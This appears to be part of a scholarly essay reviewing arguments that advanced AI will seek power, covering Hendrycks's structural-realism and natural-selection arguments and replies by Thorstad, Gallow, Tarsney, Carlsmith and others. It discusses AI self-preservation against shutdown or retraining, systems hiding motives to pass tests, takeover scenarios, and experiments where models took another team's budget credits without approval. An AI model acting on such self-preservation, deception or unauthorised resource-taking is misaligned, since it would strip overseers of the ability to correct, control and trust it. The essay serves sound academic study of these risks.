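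In one respect, the textbook understates how exposed AI systems are. Police protect citizens from one another, but nobody protects an AI system from its developer, who can retrain or delete it. A system that put its survival first would therefore lack a protector even in a stable country with good courts. This makes self-preservation the most important of the five conditions.

Self-preservation is also the condition with the weakest support. Hendrycks defends it partly by appealing to instrumental convergence, but he has already called self-preservation "a basic example of power-seeking behavior". The structural argument therefore assumes one form of power-seeking to explain others. This isn't quite circular, because an agent might start by protecting itself and go on to acquire weapons or allies. Still, the argument gives anyone who doubted that instrumental convergence leads to power-seeking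 little new reason to believe it.

The structural argument also requires a much stronger drive for self-preservation than instrumental convergence can support. Structural realists assume that survival comes before everything else. An AI system that values survival only as a means will give up survival when something else serves its goal better, as the database example shows. Hendrycks's other defence is that evolutionary pressure favours systems that preserve themselves. That pressure could in principle produce a stronger drive, but the defence relies on a separate and contested argument about how AI systems will compete.

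The rationality condition will hold for some systems and not others. Carlsmith thinks many tasks people want AI to do are too short to reward large-scale power-seeking, although some, such as helping a company grow over five years, are not. Scholars also dispute the theory when it is applied to states. In *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, Slenzok (2025) argues that Mearsheimer's assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality are each either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions. Scholars have centuries of evidence about states and still disagree about what makes them seek power, so the analogy can suggest how AI systems might behave but can't do much to confirm it.

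### Enough power, or all of it

Hendrycks acknowledges that even if all five conditions hold, they don't imply that AI systems would try to dominate humanity. Defensive realists such as Waltz think states should seek only enough power to be safe, because a state that tries to dominate provokes others into arming themselves or forming alliances. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer think a state should gain as much power as it can, and that dominance is sometimes worth pursuing. Much depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether states judge this correctly. An overconfident state may attack even when its rivals could easily resist.

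The distinction matters because the fear is that AI systems will take control from humans. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue some money, but very few want to rule the world. One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings. Each would give way if anyone asked for something else, so each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so the danger depends on how far AI systems' goals conflict with those of humans.

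Structural realism and instrumental convergence also apply best under different conditions. Structural realists describe many rivals, each strong enough to threaten the others. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts relatively little about agents in such a world, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other good things. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt most agents unless it required a very large sacrifice or they already expected to do very well without it. Carlsmith similarly notes that if one system could take over very easily and in many different ways, even a slight advantage from having taken over could motivate it. But a system that strong would have little to fear from rivals, so the structural argument would hardly apply to it. The two arguments could still reinforce each other in intermediate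 cases, for example if several AI systems feared one another and each thought it had a fair chance of winning outright. The textbook doesn't say how likely that is.

Hendrycks uses the five conditions to suggest remedies. Research on transparency might let AI systems check one another's intentions, and research on control might let them make binding promises not to attack. Better shared defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons would make dominance harder. These defences seem worth having whether or not the analogy with states is right. Transparency and binding promises between AI systems are riskier, because they could also help those systems work together against people. The passage offers no remedy for the lack of a protector, although Hendrycks observes that citizens with a reliable police force have less reason to seek power.

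He becomes more pessimistic when he turns to the worst outcomes. As power-seeking systems become more capable, he writes, people will find it harder to stop them gaining power, and the systems will depend less on humans to survive. A few pages earlier, he said that greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily make power easier to get, because rival AI systems would be improving too. Both statements could be true if the rivals keep one another in check while humans fall behind all of them. In that case no AI system would dominate, but people would be relying on a balance of power they could no longer enforce.

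## How critics received the argument

Few critics have responded directly to section 5.3 of the Overview, and there are few independent reviews of the textbook. The computer scientist Boaz Barak endorsed the book while allowing for disagreement with some of its arguments, but praise for a whole textbook is weak evidence about its ten pages on power. Tarsney cites section 5.3 by number, but only in a list of works sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. Most of the criticism addresses the wider argument that Hendrycks and colleagues share with Carlsmith and Bostrom. The main exception is a reply to Hendrycks's paper about evolution, and that reply is also relevant to part of the textbook's case.

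### Natural selection and domesticated AI

In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Hendrycks argued that competition could produce selfish AI systems even if nobody wanted them. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants survive and multiply more than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions, because companies will build many different systems, some will do better than others, and developers will copy the successful ones.

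He then argues that selfish traits will help a system spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. An agent that persuades its operators never to switch it off will also tend to last longer. Over many generations, Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems that deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

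The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selection will therefore favour selfishness. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders wanted them that way. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". They say he uses Lewontin's minimal definition to argue that AIs will undergo natural selection, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind, with nobody choosing which individuals reproduce. So far, people have chosen which AI models to develop further, and GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

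Domestication does not guarantee safety, since some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army could develop lethal AI systems while controlling every copy. The outcome depends on what people select for, and Hendrycks worries that competition will make them select badly. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators demanded them, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. These are good examples of competition failing to erode safety, but airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about it because their own lives are at risk. A company may be satisfied with an AI agent that quietly breaks rules to the company's advantage.

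Breeders can also only select against traits they can recognise. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that hides its selfish motives to pass its tests. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to the evolutionary argument, but a system might also hide its motives to protect an unselfish goal that its developers would otherwise change. That possibility comes from instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich say is outside the scope of their paper.

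The two sides also define selfishness differently. Hendrycks applies the word to behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system's goals, and says this is often true of an AI that puts someone out of work. Boudry and Friederich call an advanced AI agent selfish if its own survival is an unconditional goal. An obedient system that replaced most human workers could therefore be selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in theirs. Their reply does little to address his worry that people will hand over control to machines that are merely useful.

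They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources, they would "go feral", and blind selection could make them very dangerous. Boudry returned to this possibility in May 2026 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a response to a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who warn that AI capable of evolving might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks the feral scenario is further away than they suggest. He also finds it strange that most people who fear an AI takeover appeal to instrumental convergence, which he says rests on contested assumptions, rather than to natural selection, which he considers a proven way to produce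 selfish creatures. He evidently takes Hendrycks's evolutionary argument more seriously than the power-seeking one.

Hendrycks does not appear to have replied in print. If Boudry and Friederich are right, one part of the textbook's comparison with states is weaker, because evolutionary pressure needn't make AI systems put survival first as long as people control which systems get copied. Hendrycks would then have only instrumental convergence to support the condition that AI systems put survival first. The objection doesn't affect the Overview's three premises, which don't depend on natural selection.

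### How much power-seeking a catastrophe requires

Thorstad cites neither the Overview nor the textbook, but his criticism applies to much of what they share with Carlsmith. He separates three claims that people often make under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
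- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad observes that many writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization and then assume that Goal Pursuit follows. The argument for catastrophe requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a much stronger claim. He examines two defenses of that claim and concludes that neither succeeds.

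One defence of the argument starts from misalignment, meaning that an AI system has goals its developers didn't intend or people wouldn't want. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but argues that it can be minor, as in a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. He finds no good evidence that errors in training will be this large. In one well-known experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and collected them while ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that any current language model could explain the mistake.

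Thorstad makes the same reply to a thought experiment from Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which refused and said its aim would be to reduce suffering. The response shows that modern systems understand instructions far better than Russell's imaginary one, but it is weak evidence about how they would act. In the budget-shortcut experiments, models sometimes took another team's credits without approval, though they could probably have explained why that was wrong. But taking budget credits is far less extreme than disempowering humanity, so those experiments don't supply the evidence Thorstad asks for.

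The other defence uses mathematical theorems, especially those of Alexander Turner and colleagues. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can either shut down or move to places with more options, and ask what it would do if its values were shuffled among the possible outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one shutdown outcome and five others, all with different values, and that the agent pursues the outcome it values most. Shutdown would get the highest value in only one shuffle out of six, so most versions of the agent would avoid being switched off.

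Thorstad shows that the case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown depends heavily on how states are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might only count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still five outcomes elsewhere, randomly shuffling the values among them puts the highest value in Dreamland two times out of three. So either developers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would ignore the number of states in Dreamland because they are nearly identical. If the agent would ignore that number, then the fact that shutdown is only one state is not a good reason to expect agents to avoid it.

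Thorstad adds that we learn little about how real agents behave by considering every way their values could be rearranged. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone listed many other crimes he might commit against her, most ways of rearranging his values would favour a crime, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one. His upbringing shaped his values, just as training shapes an AI system's. The comparison is convincing as long as training works reasonably well, which many people who worry about AI dispute. Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

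The criticism of the theorems doesn't affect the Overview, which had dropped the citation to Turner and colleagues. The demand for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit affects it only in part. Thorstad asks whether a wide range of agents would seek enormous power, while Hendrycks and colleagues say only that some imperfectly controlled agents will seek power over humans. Even a rare tendency could make that true. If each of 5,000 independent systems had a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one did so would be over 99%. But thousands of copies of the same model are not independent, because they share their training. If there were only ten independent models, the chance would be about 1%.

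Thorstad's point about the degree of power is harder for Hendrycks and colleagues to avoid, because their third premise doesn't specify a degree. For their argument to work, at least one agent must seek a great deal of power and have a realistic chance of getting it, or many agents must make smaller gains that add up.

### What follows if goals are random

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia. He supposes that nobody knows anything about her goals, so he treats them as if they were drawn at random. He then asks whether being rational would make her more likely to make some choices than others.

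In a single choice between two options, it wouldn't. Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them would give her more resources. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. If σ measures how widely her possible values for each outcome are spread, then her possible values for an option A have a spread of

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to outcome W. A certain outcome has a spread of σ, while a gamble between two equally likely outcomes has a spread of about 0.71σ, because good and bad surprises partly cancel out. Options with a wider spread are more often the best on the menu, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

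Gallow also finds that Sia tends to keep more choices open. Suppose she sees ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. Finally, she tends to preserve her existing goals, since an agent with new goals might make choices she now dislikes. This is the most worrying of his results because it could give Sia a reason to resist being switched off for retraining.

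Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources or even to stay alive. He describes a game in which keeping choices open conflicts with self-preservation. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Since playing could lead to more choices, an agent with random goals will usually play. He concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

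Tarsney thinks there is more truth in instrumental convergence than Gallow does, and he treats survival differently. In his model, an agent that has been destroyed can only let events take their course, while one that survives can either do the same by doing nothing or intervene. Survival therefore gives an agent every option that destruction would, and usually more. Gallow can reply that doing nothing and being destroyed are different outcomes, and that an agent with random goals might prefer to be destroyed. This is true of random goals, but people mostly give AI agents goals about results, such as delivering coffee or fixing software. An agent with such a goal has no reason to prefer its own destruction for its own sake, so Tarsney's model probably describes it better.

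Neither result refutes the claim that some agents will seek power. If goals were random, Gallow's mathematics would support it. He proves that when Sia has n options, she chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. That minimum is 12.5% for four options and about one in 524,000 for twenty. Given enough random agents, some would choose to seek power if they had the chance, just as some would choose any other available option. But Tarsney says he has given no argument that real AI systems will have anything close to random goals, and he allows that they might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

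### Replies and revised arguments

Much of the disagreement is about how strong an argument has to be before people should act on it. Thorstad thinks a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs an equally strong defence, especially now that it influences laws and large donations. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini apply a lower standard in their survey, where they aim to show only that the argument is plausible, not to prove it. Thorstad's objections are much less damaging to a case for plausibility, which is also all the Overview needs to make.

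Carlsmith made his own argument more demanding in a later essay on power-seeking, which lists three kinds of condition that an AI system must meet before it would go rogue in the way people usually fear. The first concerns agency, since the system must act on plans, stick to them, and understand the world well enough to notice routes to power. The second concerns motives, since it must care about the results of its actions over a long enough period for power to be useful. Third, going rogue must look better to the system than its best alternative.

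Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the conditions on agency and motives, or come close, because such systems will be useful. He is much less sure about incentives, even for superintelligent systems. He has conceded much to the critics here, since he no longer treats the usefulness of power as enough to predict that a system will seek it. He still thinks humanity could become dangerously dependent on AI systems choosing not to seek power, because the systems people use to restrain a rogue one could also stop following human instructions.

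Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to strengthen the argument by adding assumptions about how people will treat AI systems. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, they respond to a critic's point that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. They reply that states deter one another partly because their strength is comparable, and people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They accept Gallow's point that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail if nobody knows anything about a system's goals. But they argue that AI systems might operate in a hostile environment, where people constantly destroy and replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for power or survival would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

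This argument resembles Hendrycks's use of structural realism in the textbook, except that the threat comes from humans, who are also at risk of losing control. Like his, it applies only to a system that cares about surviving or about goals that others could frustrate. A system that wanted its developers to correct it would not regard retraining as an attack. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by treating the strength of the system's desire for power, the harshness of its treatment and the chance of catastrophe as separate questions. They claim only that the answers should lower the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points.

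AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) goes further in giving up the traditional argument. Its title refers to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the solar system into machinery for making and counting paperclips. Peter Salib and his co-authors argue that language models behave differently because they learned largely by imitating human text and have acquired vaguely human goals. They say this seems to refute the concerns about instrumental convergence. That claim is too strong, because usefulness still influenced what the models did in the budget-shortcut experiments, even though they weren't trying to maximise anything on a cosmic scale. Salib and his co-authors also warn that newer reasoning models learn partly by being rewarded for correct answers, which could make them less human-like.

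Salib and his co-authors argue that human-like systems would still be dangerous, since humans are dangerous to one another. People and AI systems would compete for scarce resources, and each side's behaviour would depend on what it expected from the other. This resembles the textbook's comparison with states, but the proposed remedy is different. Salib and his co-authors would let sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that they would gain more from cooperating. Hendrycks has warned that granting AI systems rights, such as a right not to be deactivated, could make it harder for people to take back control. Property rights are less drastic, but they would still give AI systems a legal way to accumulate resources.

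The article appeared in AI Frontiers, which receives support from Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, and lists him as editor-in-chief. Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the hostile-environment reply, is a senior editor there, and Gallow is a former fellow of the Center. To its credit, the Center has supported some of the best criticism of an argument Hendrycks helped to popularise. But these ties also make several participants in the debate less independent of one another than they appear from their separate publications.
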